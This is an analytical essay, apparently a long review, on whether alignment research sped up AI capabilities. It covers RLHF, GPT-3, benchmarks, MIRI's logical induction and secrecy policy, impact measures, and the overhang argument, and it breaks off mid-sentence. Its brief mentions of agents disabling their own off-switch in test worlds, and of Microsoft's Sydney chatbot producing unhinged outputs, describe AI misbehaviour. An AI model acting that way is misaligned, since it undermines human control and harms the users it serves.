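Ren and colleagues conclude that many methods for scalable oversight are repackaged ways of answering questions better. GPQA can reasonably be defended against this criticism, because an oversight experiment can keep the model fixed and vary only the help the human supervisor gets, which makes differences between models irrelevant. Ren and colleagues answer that norms about how to use a benchmark are weak, since later researchers ignore them once the benchmark becomes popular, and GPQA's history supports them.

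As with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, none of these correlations shows that work on a benchmark makes models more capable. Larger training runs raise both kinds of score, and GPQA's correlation with the computing power used in training was 77.2%, almost the same as its correlation with capability. The sample included models such as Llama-2 that came out before GPQA, so nobody could have built them to do well on it. The correlation also doesn't show what would happen if a developer tried to raise one score directly, since a model could get a perfect score on GPQA by memorising the answers and learn very little else.

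An experiment would have to train the same model with and without the benchmark as a target, then test its other abilities. Anthropic's August 2026 study did roughly this, though on small models and for a different purpose. The models' general knowledge was mostly unchanged, which suggests that a developer can work on some safety benchmarks without making models more capable, but the study did not use GPQA as a target.

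### Whether others would have written the tests

AI companies clearly wanted tests like these. OpenAI released the GSM8K word problems seven months after MATH, and Google's researchers used them to demonstrate chain-of-thought prompting. Many of the MATH problems were already on a public website, so another group could have collected them. Around the time METR published its first graph, OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, a test made up of 1,400 freelance programming jobs worth over $1 million in total. Developers were also using SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs that included estimates of how long each fix would take a person. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it and found another exponential trend, so somebody else could have drawn a similar graph from existing data.

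Later tests are weaker evidence. *SuperGPQA* (2025) covers 285 graduate disciplines, and *MathNet* (2026) has 30,676 olympiad-level problems. Both show that other researchers are willing to write such tests, but SuperGPQA's designers could copy GPQA.

The argument for scarcity is that models quickly reach high scores on benchmarks and few people write replacements. Hendrycks was the lead author of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, according to Understanding AI. He then co-wrote a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% for Gemini 3.1. Long tasks are even harder to write, because people have to complete them to establish how long they take. AI has not yet ended the shortage. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of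 them useful, according to MIT Technology Review's report as relayed by Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

But companies may have good private tests even if good public ones are scarce. METR (2026) notes that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating how well models do real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, which it calls hard. If the companies already train on tasks at least as realistic as METR's, then METR's tasks probably add little to their training, and the graph's main possible contribution to capabilities is the attention it brings. MATH is different because large sets of hard problems with worked solutions were rarer in 2021, and OpenAI used this one for training. Of the three examples, it has the strongest evidence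 of uptake, though the weakest evidence of a safety motive.

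## Theoretical work and ideas kept unpublished

AI developers have made some documented use of most of the candidates so far, but no known use of a good deal of other alignment research, much of it theoretical. Some alignment researchers also say they withheld ideas because they feared that developers would use them. The usual lists of cases omit the theoretical work because developers had no evident need for it, and the unpublished ideas because developers had little chance to learn of them from the people who withheld them.

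### What MIRI studied

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the best-known theoretical programme. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argues that more resources help with nearly any goal, so a superintelligent AI would by default have reason to take resources that people are using. The work clearly meets the test of motive.

MIRI's researchers thought that nobody yet understood reasoning machines well enough to say precisely what aligning one would involve. Nate Soares (2018), who then ran MIRI, described the central difficulty in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than it. It also has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. Soares called the aim of this research "deconfusion". He hoped that solving one of these problems would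 let later developers see the alignment problem clearly, much as Newton's mechanics lets engineers see what a Moon landing requires, but he did not expect a solution to tell anyone how to build a safe AI.

### Logical induction

MIRI's most substantial result of this kind concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a 10% probability to its being a 7, but the standard rules of probability forbid this. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from any other truth, including 1 + 1 = 2, and the rules require a conclusion to be at least as probable as whatever implies it. An ideal reasoner must therefore be certain of every mathematical truth from the start, which is impossible for any person or computer.

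*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced these rules with a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days that have passed.

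Three simple traders show how much this one condition demands.

- If a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of receiving $1. A logical inductor must eventually stop offering such bargains, so its probabilities for the two come to add up to 1.
- Suppose the price of "this digit of π is a 7" stays at 5 cents for later and later digits. If nobody has a quick way to predict them, about one share in ten pays out, and a trader who keeps buying gains 5 cents a share on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents.
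- A trader can buy one share of a statement when its price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. This never costs more than $1 in total. If the price sank all the way to zero, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares, so it can reach zero only if the statement is disprovable.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor also learns to give high probabilities to theorems long before anyone could prove them, if an efficient program can generate the list of theorems. It learns to estimate its own probabilities accurately, without the paradoxes that usually arise when a system reasons about itself.

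"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that meets the condition, but its design makes it impractical for any serious problem. On day n, the algorithm simulates the first n programs on a list of all efficient traders, limits what each can lose, and combines them into one large trader. It then finds prices at which this large trader could gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These gains never add up to more than $1, so no trader on the list can make unlimited profits.

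Finding the prices takes most of the computation. The algorithm tries possible sets of prices one after another and checks each against every combination of true and false for the statements being traded. With 100 statements, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, to check for each set of prices. There is also no general way to calculate how many days must pass before the probabilities become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and described the running time as abysmal.

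"Logical Induction" expresses the hope that its theory will lead to practical methods. It compares the theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can carry out exactly. Solomonoff's basic idea of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. An efficient method that borrowed from logical induction in the same way could help an AI reason about programs it has no time to run, which would advance capabilities.

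There is little sign of such a descendant. Soares, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, said in 2018 that machine-learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction". He had no obvious reason to play down his own result, though his remark is eight years old. The training methods that OpenAI and DeepSeek have since described rely on human ratings and automatic checks of answers, and contain nothing resembling logical induction's market of traders. Ngo criticises alignment research but makes an exception for this kind of theory, saying in the discussion under *What just happened?* that it is "going great".

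### Impact measures

Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, began working on impact measures in 2018. It seemed hard to specify exactly what an AI should do, such as how to clean a room, but easier to penalise it for doing anything drastic along the way. Earlier researchers had measured how much an action changed the physical world. Turner thought this missed the point, since a bomb in an empty desert harms nobody. He proposed instead to measure how much an action changes what the agent is able to achieve, and called the method attainable utility preservation. In simplified form:

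adjusted reward = R − λ · average of | V(action) − V(doing nothing) |

R is the ordinary reward for the action, and V is how well the agent could pursue some other goal afterwards. The average covers a set of randomly generated goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose pushing a crate into a corner, where it will stay stuck, earns a reward of 1 but changes V by 3 on average. With λ at 0.5, the adjusted reward is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent does better by going round the crate. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages the agent from acquiring power.

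The method worked in tiny simulated worlds, where agents had to reach a goal without trapping a crate or disabling their own off-switch. In 2020 Turner and his co-authors showed that it also worked in a much larger game. The agent learned to destroy red patterns and leave fragile green ones alone, although nobody had specified that the green ones mattered.

In October 2024, Turner wrote that the research "has not yet mattered" for artificial general intelligence. He had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and reinforcement learning in simulated games. A robot controlled by a language model would probably understand that someone who wants a clean room doesn't want broken vases, though it might still break one through clumsiness. He thought his method might one day make AI agents check with people before taking drastic actions, but that simply asking them to check might be enough.

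This is one researcher's verdict on his own work, and a company could use a similar penalty without saying so. The verdict is credible, though, because it goes against his interest. It is also unclear how adoption would have affected capabilities. The penalty makes an agent do less, the opposite of a direct capability gain, but a company might sell more agents if customers trusted them not to cause damage.

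Turner's later research on steering language models by adding vectors to their internal activity inspired dozens of follow-up papers, although it brought Google little practical benefit. Other researchers could immediately try the method on models they already had, whereas logical induction and impact measures gave them nothing they could try so quickly.

Some alignment theorists find this reassuring. They argue that engineers ignore almost every theoretical idea until somebody demonstrates that it works, so publishing theory is nearly as safe as keeping it secret. Others reply that the rare researcher who is trying to invent the next kind of AI reads obscure papers and knows what to look for. As with interpretability, the danger may also grow as the work becomes more useful, and most of the necessary pieces may already be published by the time the danger is obvious.

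### MIRI's secrecy policy

MIRI did not want to rely on others ignoring its work. Even before it had a formal policy, it tried to make sure that logical induction was safe to release. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, called these efforts paranoid, given that the result involved "no practical engineering at all". In November 2018, Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

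The announcement came with a new line of research. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters in many small steps to improve results, and the resulting systems are hard to understand. MIRI wanted to find an alternative that would be as widely applicable but easier to understand and align. It wasn't trying to beat existing methods on speed, and Soares expected most outsiders to see no practical interest in the research.

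Soares used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't tell whether success would be dangerous. One was interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". This guards against rounding errors but doesn't make calculation any faster, so an alignment theory of this kind would be harmless to publish. The other was probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the development of machine learning, which can. He thought an alignment theory might resemble either, and that it could take years to find out which.

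MIRI had reasons for secrecy besides the fear of advancing capabilities. Soares reported that its researchers had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Writing up half-formed ideas also took time, and few outsiders found them useful. But he expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get outside criticism, and other people might waste time rediscovering its results.

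The policy is therefore poor evidence that MIRI had found anything dangerous. Soares acknowledged that some of the fears might turn out to be "paranoid or silly", and said MIRI's current insights weren't of much practical use. A group with nothing dangerous to hide could have adopted the same policy to help its members concentrate.

Little is publicly known about what the private research produced. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that the policy was in force and that the organisation had hired three more researchers, including Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later came to regard their alignment research as a failure. That research could still have produced something useful for capabilities, and outsiders can't check whether it did. But leading AI models still learn by gradient descent, so if MIRI found a practical replacement,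 it has had no visible effect.

According to *What just happened?*, Ngo's understanding is that MIRI once hoped to build artificial general intelligence itself, from its own theory, because it thought that aligning systems built by ordinary methods was probably infeasible. Others dispute how serious this plan was. If MIRI had carried it out, its alignment research would also have been capabilities research.

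### Janus and chain-of-thought prompting

*What just happened?* praises MIRI and the pseudonymous writer Janus for their restraint. Ngo writes that Janus knew of chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream. His understanding is that she didn't publicise it widely because she was concerned about speeding up AI. This is second-hand testimony, and Ngo cites no dated document. He is more certain that Janus knew of the technique than of her reason for holding back.

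The claim is plausible because anyone with access to GPT-3 could have made the discovery by typing a suitable prompt. Andy Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before Google's chain-of-thought paper of January 2022. During that time, the model could do more than its developers had realised.

The idea also appeared in print during this period. In February 2021 Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published a paper on prompting that recommended having a model break a problem into parts before answering. In November 2021 Maxwell Nye and co-authors, mostly at Google, reported that language models did better at multi-step calculations when trained to write their working on a "scratchpad". If Janus had promoted the technique in late 2020, she could have brought forward its wide use by a year or so at most. The gain might have been much smaller, since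 the February 2021 paper didn't make the technique mainstream. Google's paper did, by measuring large improvements on standard tests with models that few people outside the company could run.

### The Prague group's unwritten ideas

The other claim comes from Jan, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague. In a comment under *What just happened?*, he wrote that the group had discussed several ways to get more out of language models at its first retreat in early 2023. They thought the models did worse because they had nowhere to work things out, as people do on paper or a whiteboard. They also thought developers should obviously build harnesses, or scaffolding, software that gives a model tools and lets it act repeatedly towards a goal. They discussed why models were bad at such tasks and what might help. Jan recalls that these seemed to be easy ways to advance capabilities,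 so the group wrote nothing about them and returned to its theoretical research.

Jan's account is first-hand, but he wrote it more than three years later and offers no notes from the retreat. The parts he describes were not new even at the time of the retreat. Google's scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers were already out, and in October 2022 Shunyu Yao and co-authors had published ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Auto-GPT, a popular program that had GPT-4 pursue goals on its own, appeared in March 2023. Gwern Branwen's bibliography of research on model reasoning lists several further papers from that year, including Language Agent Tree Search, which combines reasoning, acting and planning. The group may have had better versions of these ideas than the published ones. If it did not, keeping them unpublished probably delayed progress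 by a few months at most.

Jan told the story to make the point that researchers get almost no credit for steps they don't take. He thought that if ACS had worked on getting more out of language models, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money until its funding improved in 2026. Ngo answered that communities that do give such credit will be better at achieving their goals in the long run. Another commenter raised the practical problem that anyone can claim credit for not doing something.

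### What withheld ideas do to the record

If either account is right, a list of published cases undercounts the capabilities ideas that alignment researchers have had. It understates the harm from those ideas much less, because an idea can't do much to advance the field if it stays within a small group that doesn't train large models. Publishing an idea also wouldn't have sped up the field much if other groups soon arrived at the same idea.

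An unpublished idea can still reach developers. OpenAI could use its scaling results before it published them, and Geoffrey Irving took what he had learned there to DeepMind. The low estimate of harm therefore applies only to ideas that reached no developer, and outsiders can't easily tell which ideas those are.

One commenter under *What just happened?* suggested that researchers could keep a better record by posting a hash of each idea they withhold, then revealing the idea once others have published it or gone beyond it. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from a good hash to the text, or find a different text that matches it. A researcher who posted a hash in 2020 and revealed the text in 2022 could therefore prove that the text existed in 2020. The text should include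 some random characters, or a rival could guess a short idea and check the guess against the hash.

The method proves that somebody wrote an idea down, but not that they believed in it. A researcher could post hashes of a hundred conflicting predictions and reveal only the ones that came true, so readers would also need to know how many were never revealed. A commenter who had considered using hashes for their own ideas objected that showing they had a good version of an idea would require describing it in detail and perhaps testing it, which is a lot of work for something they don't intend to pursue.

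Another commenter guessed that having an idea is a fairly small part of the difficulty of making an advance. Someone replied that this is true only because most ideas are bad, and that having the right one matters a great deal. The history of chain-of-thought prompting gives some support to both views. The idea could be stated in one sentence and greatly improved existing models, but it was in print for almost a year before Google's researchers tested it thoroughly enough for the rest of the field to adopt it.

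## How the cases compare and how much sooner the advances came

Any estimate of how alignment research affected capabilities has to rest on work that AI developers did themselves or could read, because ideas that alignment researchers kept private have had no known effect on AI systems. The table applies the four tests to that work and includes one theoretical result for comparison.

| Case | Motive | Priority | Uptake | Time gained |
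|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for language models | Largely safety | Old idea, new at this scale | Every leading developer | 8 months to 2 years |
| AI feedback | Largely safety | Partly new | Several developers, including DeepSeek | Probably months |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Partly safety | Larger versions of a known design | Whole field | 0 to 2 years |
| Process supervision | Mixed | Partly new | OpenAI's research; unknown in o1 | Little |
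| Induction heads | Safety | New | H3, Hyena and Mamba; little sign in leading models | Little |
| Scaling laws | No stated safety aim | Extended earlier work | Whole field | Unclear |
| PPO | No stated safety aim | Partly new | Wide | Unclear |
| GELU | No stated safety aim | New | Wide | Little |
| MATH | No stated safety aim | New collection | OpenAI trained on it | Little |
| GPQA and METR's time horizon | Safety | New | Mostly for reporting results | Little |
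| Logical induction | Safety | New | None known | None known |

RLHF is the only alignment-motivated case that was both universally adopted and developed substantially sooner as a result, though AI feedback comes closest. Both, like GPT-3, needed things that few people outside AI companies had, such as a very large model, paid labellers and a lot of computing. The researchers worked for the companies that went on to sell the results, so adoption didn't depend on someone coming across their papers, and customers wanted what they produced. The discovery of induction heads, by contrast, offered nothing to sell, and most of the people who built on it were at universities.

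The strong cases differ in how directly they concern alignment. RLHF changes what a model is trained to do, while GPT-3 only gave alignment researchers a better model to study. The cases also depend on one another. RLHF became valuable because GPT-3 existed, and AI feedback replaced part of RLHF. Adding up the time gained in each case would therefore count some months twice.

### Estimating the time gained

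If two groups made an advance independently, it would probably have come soon anyway. This happens often. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. If the second group knew nothing of the first group's work, the time between the two is a fair estimate of how much sooner the first group brought the advance.

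In AI, the second group usually knows about the first group's work. The gap between their publications underestimates how much sooner the advance came if the second group copied the first or learned from it that the advance was possible, as DeepSeek did from o1. The gap overestimates it if rivals dropped their own projects once another group had published.

Without a clean second discovery, one can ask who else was working on the problem and how likely each group was to solve it in a given year. If k other groups work independently, and each has a probability p of succeeding in a year, the average further wait is

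wait = 1 / (k · λ) years, where λ = −ln(1 − p)

Suppose an alignment group makes an advance that five other groups were pursuing, each with a 20% chance of succeeding in a given year. Then λ is about 0.22, and without the alignment group the world would have waited about 11 months. But suppose three of the five are also alignment groups. If no alignment group had worked on the problem, only two groups would have remained, and the wait would have been about 27 months.

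This arithmetic illustrates Ngo's complaint about the building of ChatGPT. Each alignment researcher in the example can say that somebody else would have made the advance within a year, but most of those other people are alignment researchers using the same excuse. The 27-month figure is the right one for judging alignment research as a whole. Ngo advises against using the 11-month figure even for one researcher deciding whether to leave a project. He thinks people should assume they are choosing on behalf of many others, partly because others will copy them or reason in the same way. One commenter replied that people's decisions are much less closely linked than this advice assumes.

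### RLHF

OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022. Anthropic and DeepMind described their own RLHF assistants later that year, but alignment researchers led that work too, some of them formerly at OpenAI. The nearest approach from outside this network was probably Google's LaMDA, which Google also described in January 2022. LaMDA learned to predict people's ratings of its answers, and the system used those predictions to filter and rank possible replies, but Google did not report using reinforcement learning to make the model write better ones. Meta published a detailed account of RLHF chat models in July 2023, 18 months after InstructGPT, but by then it had seen ChatGPT.

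If three groups outside the network (Google's LaMDA team, Meta's chatbot researchers, and universities counted as one group) could each have taken the remaining step with a 40% chance a year, the average wait would have been about 8 months. With a 15% chance each, it would have been about 25 months. The higher chance fits the fact that the ingredients were public and the commercial use was obvious, but Google had LaMDA and had not publicly taken the step by the time ChatGPT came out, which fits the lower chance. Treating the groups as independent probably makes both waits too short, because all three might have overlooked RLHF for the same reason, as Hassabis did at DeepMind.

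A substitute for RLHF might have made the wait for it matter less. Ngo argues that a chatbot without RLHF would have been a much worse product, and gives the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. According to *What just happened?*, Sydney had no RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". Microsoft has not published how it trained Sydney, so the claim about RLHF is hard to check. If Ngo is right about the training, Sydney also shows that a large company was willing to launch a chatbot without RLHF.

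These estimates are of how much sooner the method arrived, not how much sooner AI as a whole advanced. A method that arrives a year early brings the field forward by a year only if nothing else can progress without it. Developers without RLHF would have continued to train larger models and fine-tune them on good examples. An RLHF that arrived a year or more early is therefore compatible with Christiano's guess that ChatGPT brought general human-level AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and with Habryka's guess of 8 to 16 weeks.

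### GPT-3

The growth of other companies' language models gives an estimate of how much sooner GPT-3 came. Nvidia announced a model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, so the largest models outside OpenAI were doubling in size about every six months. At that rate, another company would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in about October 2021, 17 months after OpenAI published its paper. Huawei and the South Korean company Naver announced models with 200 billion or more parameters sooner than that, in April and May 2021, but they were following OpenAI's example. A developer who had never seen GPT-3's results might have hesitated to pay for such a model, so a wait of two years is also plausible.

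These figures measure OpenAI's lead, and safety was only one reason for it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had long favoured larger networks, and the company needed a way to compete with DeepMind. Amodei's argument that alignment research needed stronger models brought a model like GPT-3 forward by one to two years if it was decisive, and by nothing if OpenAI would have built GPT-3 at the same time anyway. No public evidence establishes which is closer to the truth.

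### The share of overall progress

These advances came amid several years of other improvements. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and co-authors used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly algorithms had improved. They found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, and that growth in computing contributed more to performance over the period than better algorithms did.

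In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and co-authors investigated which innovations had made algorithms more efficient. The earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain by 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models, those they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other papers that the untested ones added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help more as models grow. In total, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain. At the scale of the largest models, they attributed about nine-tenths of it to replacing older recurrent networks with the Transformer and replacing Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing a computing budget with the Chinchilla rule.

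Neither change came from alignment research. Google researchers designed the Transformer for translation, and DeepMind developed Chinchilla as part of its work on larger models. Counting advances by who made them instead of why changes this less than one might expect. The GELU is one of the many small improvements, and Kaplan and colleagues' rule counts as the inefficient practice that Chinchilla replaced. According to formulas that later researchers fitted, OpenAI could have matched GPT-3's loss with roughly half the computing by training a smaller model on more text. At Ho and co-authors' rate, that saving equals about eight months of algorithmic progress. The smooth scaling trend still helped developers decide to spend more, but this kind of account doesn't include that effect.

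On the best published accounts, the alignment-motivated share of progress in pre-training algorithms is close to zero. But these accounts leave out post-training, where alignment researchers contributed most. Ho and co-authors measured how well models predict text, which RLHF, AI feedback and process supervision are not meant to improve. Davidson and co-authors surveyed methods for improving trained models in 2023. They estimated that most of these methods improved performance on the tasks they helped with by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. At the rate of algorithmic progress Ho and co-authors estimated, a fivefold gain takes about 19 months.

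RLHF can look far larger still, because labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 about 135 times its size. InstructGPT was better at giving people the kind of answer they wanted, but it did not have the larger model's knowledge. It would therefore be misleading to treat the result as a 135-fold gain in efficiency, which would equal nearly five years of algorithmic progress. The example shows why people looking at the same history can put the share at almost nothing or at a great deal, depending on which output they measure.

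Accounts that cover only algorithms also leave out investment. Since computing contributed more than algorithms did, a product that attracted investment could have mattered more than any new method. Habryka's estimate of the extra investment due to ChatGPT equalled 2% to 5% of AI investment in 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold, an extra 5% equals about 13 days of growth and an extra 2% about 5 days. The effect would be larger if the new money went mainly to the largest training runs, as Habryka expected, or if ChatGPT raised the rate of growth for several years. By 2025, according to figures in *What just happened?*, AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth over nine months. It is not clear how much of that investment would have come without ChatGPT.

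*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300 and, as a guess, the total number of people working on machine learning and AI at 100,000 or more. If the 300 had advanced capabilities at the average rate, they would have contributed at most about 0.3% of the progress. Ngo's thesis requires them to have been far more influential than that. He says they were, because people who think clearly enough to take alignment seriously can produce "orders of magnitude more capabilities progress" than equally clever mainstream researchers. A small group did have that kind of influence through RLHF, but the accounts of pre-training show no sign of it. Safety researchers' influence may partly be explained by where they worked. The same essay counted about 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team in a company of about 400, a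 much higher proportion than in the field as a whole.

### The 2026 dispute over costs and benefits

Ngo argues that alignment researchers played a "major role" in advancing the frontier over the last decade, and that they justified this with claims about what would otherwise have happened. He thinks such claims are so hard to check that they can be used to excuse almost anything. He says he is not confident the acceleration was bad for the world, because he cannot reliably reason about consequences on that scale. But he is confident that people who keep producing the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power.

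Several readers of *What just happened?* thought that Ngo could not separate these questions. One argued that the researchers being criticised had never denied that speeding up AI was harmful, but had said that other benefits could outweigh the harm, so a critic has to estimate both. Ngo answered that he could not show the harm was greater, for the same reason that the researchers could not show it was smaller. He proposed that the community treat appeals to such counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has a record of integrity, such as publicly criticising an employer. The reader saw no good alternative to reasoning about counterfactuals and thought this norm would rule out too many worthwhile plans.

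The critic is right that nobody can avoid the estimates, because calling RLHF harmful or harmless already assumes something about what would have happened without it. Ngo's norm makes more sense as a demand that people state their assumptions before they know how things will turn out. Elsewhere in the essay, he similarly proposes that people publish the beliefs a decision depends on and say so when events disprove them.

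Sam Marks of Anthropic made the fullest case for counting the benefits. He accepted that he was following much the same policy as Christiano and Jan Leike, and said he should abandon it if their work had made things worse. He agreed with many of Ngo's examples of alignment research making AI more commercially valuable, but thought this was basically inevitable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He pointed out that current systems are capable enough to cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, and he wanted Ngo to show that alignment research deserved no credit for that. He also thought that companies still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, and only secondarily on alignment.

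Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but thought most of this was luck. Marks accepted that luck had played a large part. Neither offered a way to divide the credit. As with the harms, that would require knowing how models would behave if no one who worried about AI risk had helped to train them.

Raemon, another commenter, argued that much of the useful work would have happened anyway, because companies have their own reasons to fix obvious problems that put customers off. In Raemon's view, solving such a problem early doesn't give the world more time to benefit, because it also brings forward the next generation of models. Raemon therefore expected commercially useful safety work to be "probably worse than useless" unless someone had a specific argument against this, and thought that alignment researchers should spend the time before a crisis on problems that companies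 would neglect. Someone replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough for the world to pause until it is solved, so companies might fix it too late or only in part.

In a related concession, Marks said that people without a safety motive can often take over alignment work that also improves products. If so, a safety researcher who does this work saves the company little time, but also adds little safety. Estimates of the harm and the benefit must make the same assumption about what would have happened without the researcher. One commenter accused people who claim that speeding everything up makes AI safer of "accounting fraud", because they assume that their good effects would not have happened without them but that their bad effects were inevitable. It is just as easy to make the opposite error of blaming researchers for every gain in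 capability while assuming that companies would have achieved every gain in safety anyway.

Another defence is that the community improved alignment at each level of capability, even if it made each level arrive sooner. A commenter suggested testing this by imagining that nobody had ever worried about AI risk. Companies would have reached today's capabilities later, but probably with less understanding of how to control the systems. Ngo's supporters preferred to compare the real history with one in which the same people had cared about AI risk but refused to work on capabilities. One of them estimated that 90% of the Anthropic staff who might have done alignment research were working on capabilities instead. Both sides largely accepted that the community can look good in the first comparison and bad in the second. The first is more relevant to whether the field has done any good, and the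 second to what its members should do next.

People also disagreed about how much the community could have changed. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to an earlier retrospective by Ngo, doubts that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could have held back the frontier by agreement. Citing Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, it says that Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, and that xAI's Grok 4 had caught up with OpenAI's o3 a year later. Any agreement would have had to include or restrain these companies. The argument is good for 2024 and 2025 but weaker for 2020 to 2022, when the alignment-motivated groups were further ahead. The followers had also learned from the leaders' models and papers, so their speed doesn't show how fast they would have moved without them.

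The largest estimate in the discussion came from a commenter who was partly defending the community. They estimated that it had accelerated AI by at most 24 to 48 months, because other organisations had begun scaling up neural networks as early as 2012, but they offered no calculation. To reach four years, alignment researchers would have to have made two advances two years sooner, each of which was holding up the whole field.

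### The overhang argument

Some people who accept that alignment researchers sped up AI progress say this made AI safer. Their argument concerns overhangs, which are unused resources that developers could later exploit quickly. The usual example is a hardware overhang, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already debating in 2008.

Suppose the computing power available to AI developers quadruples every two years regardless of what they do, from 1 unit in year 0 to 64 in year 6 and 256 in year 8. A field that always uses all of it takes two years to go from 64-unit to 256-unit models. If models in that range are powerful enough to be alarming but not yet beyond control, people have those two years to study them and pass laws. A field that held back until year 7 and then rushed might pass through the same range in a few months. Holding back would not have delayed the 256-unit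 model, because nobody could have built one before year 8.

Ngo objects to the assumption that computing grows at the same rate whatever developers do. If early successes attract enough money for computing to grow fourfold every year, the 256-unit model arrives in year 4. He thinks this is roughly what happened, and notes that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. He also objects that different safety advocates used the argument to support speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, each assuming that some other limit would keep progress slow. *What just happened?* calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limit is always whatever nobody in AI safety has yet decided to work on.

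One of his examples is Sam Altman, who argued in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the compute overhang. Altman was later reported to be planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing that he had presented as a danger. This is evidence about Altman's sincerity more than about the argument, which could be correct even if he didn't believe it.

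A defender of the argument replied that Ngo had misread it, and that its point is only that progress will be slower once AI reaches a given level, not that early progress leaves the date of powerful AI unchanged. In the example, even the faster-growing field takes a year to get from 64 units to 256, which is longer than a few months. The drawback is that the 256-unit model arrives four years sooner. Whether the slower progress is worth that depends on how much more useful a month of safety work is when researchers can study nearly dangerous models. The defender also acknowledged that the argument weakens if impressive demonstrations draw in more hardware investment, but had not worked out by how much.

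The two sides also disagreed about what happens if AI rapidly improves its own software without needing more chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but pointed out that many safety researchers do, and that using up the hardware overhang would then have brought the dangerous moment closer. The defender answered that the process would still run more slowly on fewer chips, so an early start would be better. Another commenter accepted the logic but thought the timing had turned out badly, because if AI starts to improve itself in the next two or three years, chip investment will be growing fastest then, and early progress in language models helped to start that investment.

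One commenter who had found the overhang argument extremely convincing said that recent events were reasonable evidence against it, because delaying the language-model boom by four years would probably not have made later progress much faster. Marks, who defended most of Christiano's other reasons for his past work, said that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

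## How much the absence of examples proves

People who think alignment research does little harm often point to how few cases of harm anyone can name. On 2 May 2024, Leake asked alignment researchers to stop publishing their ideas about AI. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who posts as LawrenceC and has worked at METR and Redwood Research, replied by asking for examples.

### The 2024 exchange

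Leake co-founded Orthogonal, a small organisation that studies the theory of goal-directed systems, and leads its research. She argued against spreading ideas about AI without relying on famous examples. In her view, the danger from AI depends on many small influences, so researchers shouldn't publish something that helps capabilities more than alignment, even if its effect is minor. She also thought alignment researchers need other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers do, because anyone who reasons well enough to work on alignment has probably had many of those ideas already. She thought even repeating a published idea could do harm, since most people haven't noticed everything useful in print.

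Chan's argument against her runs roughly as follows:

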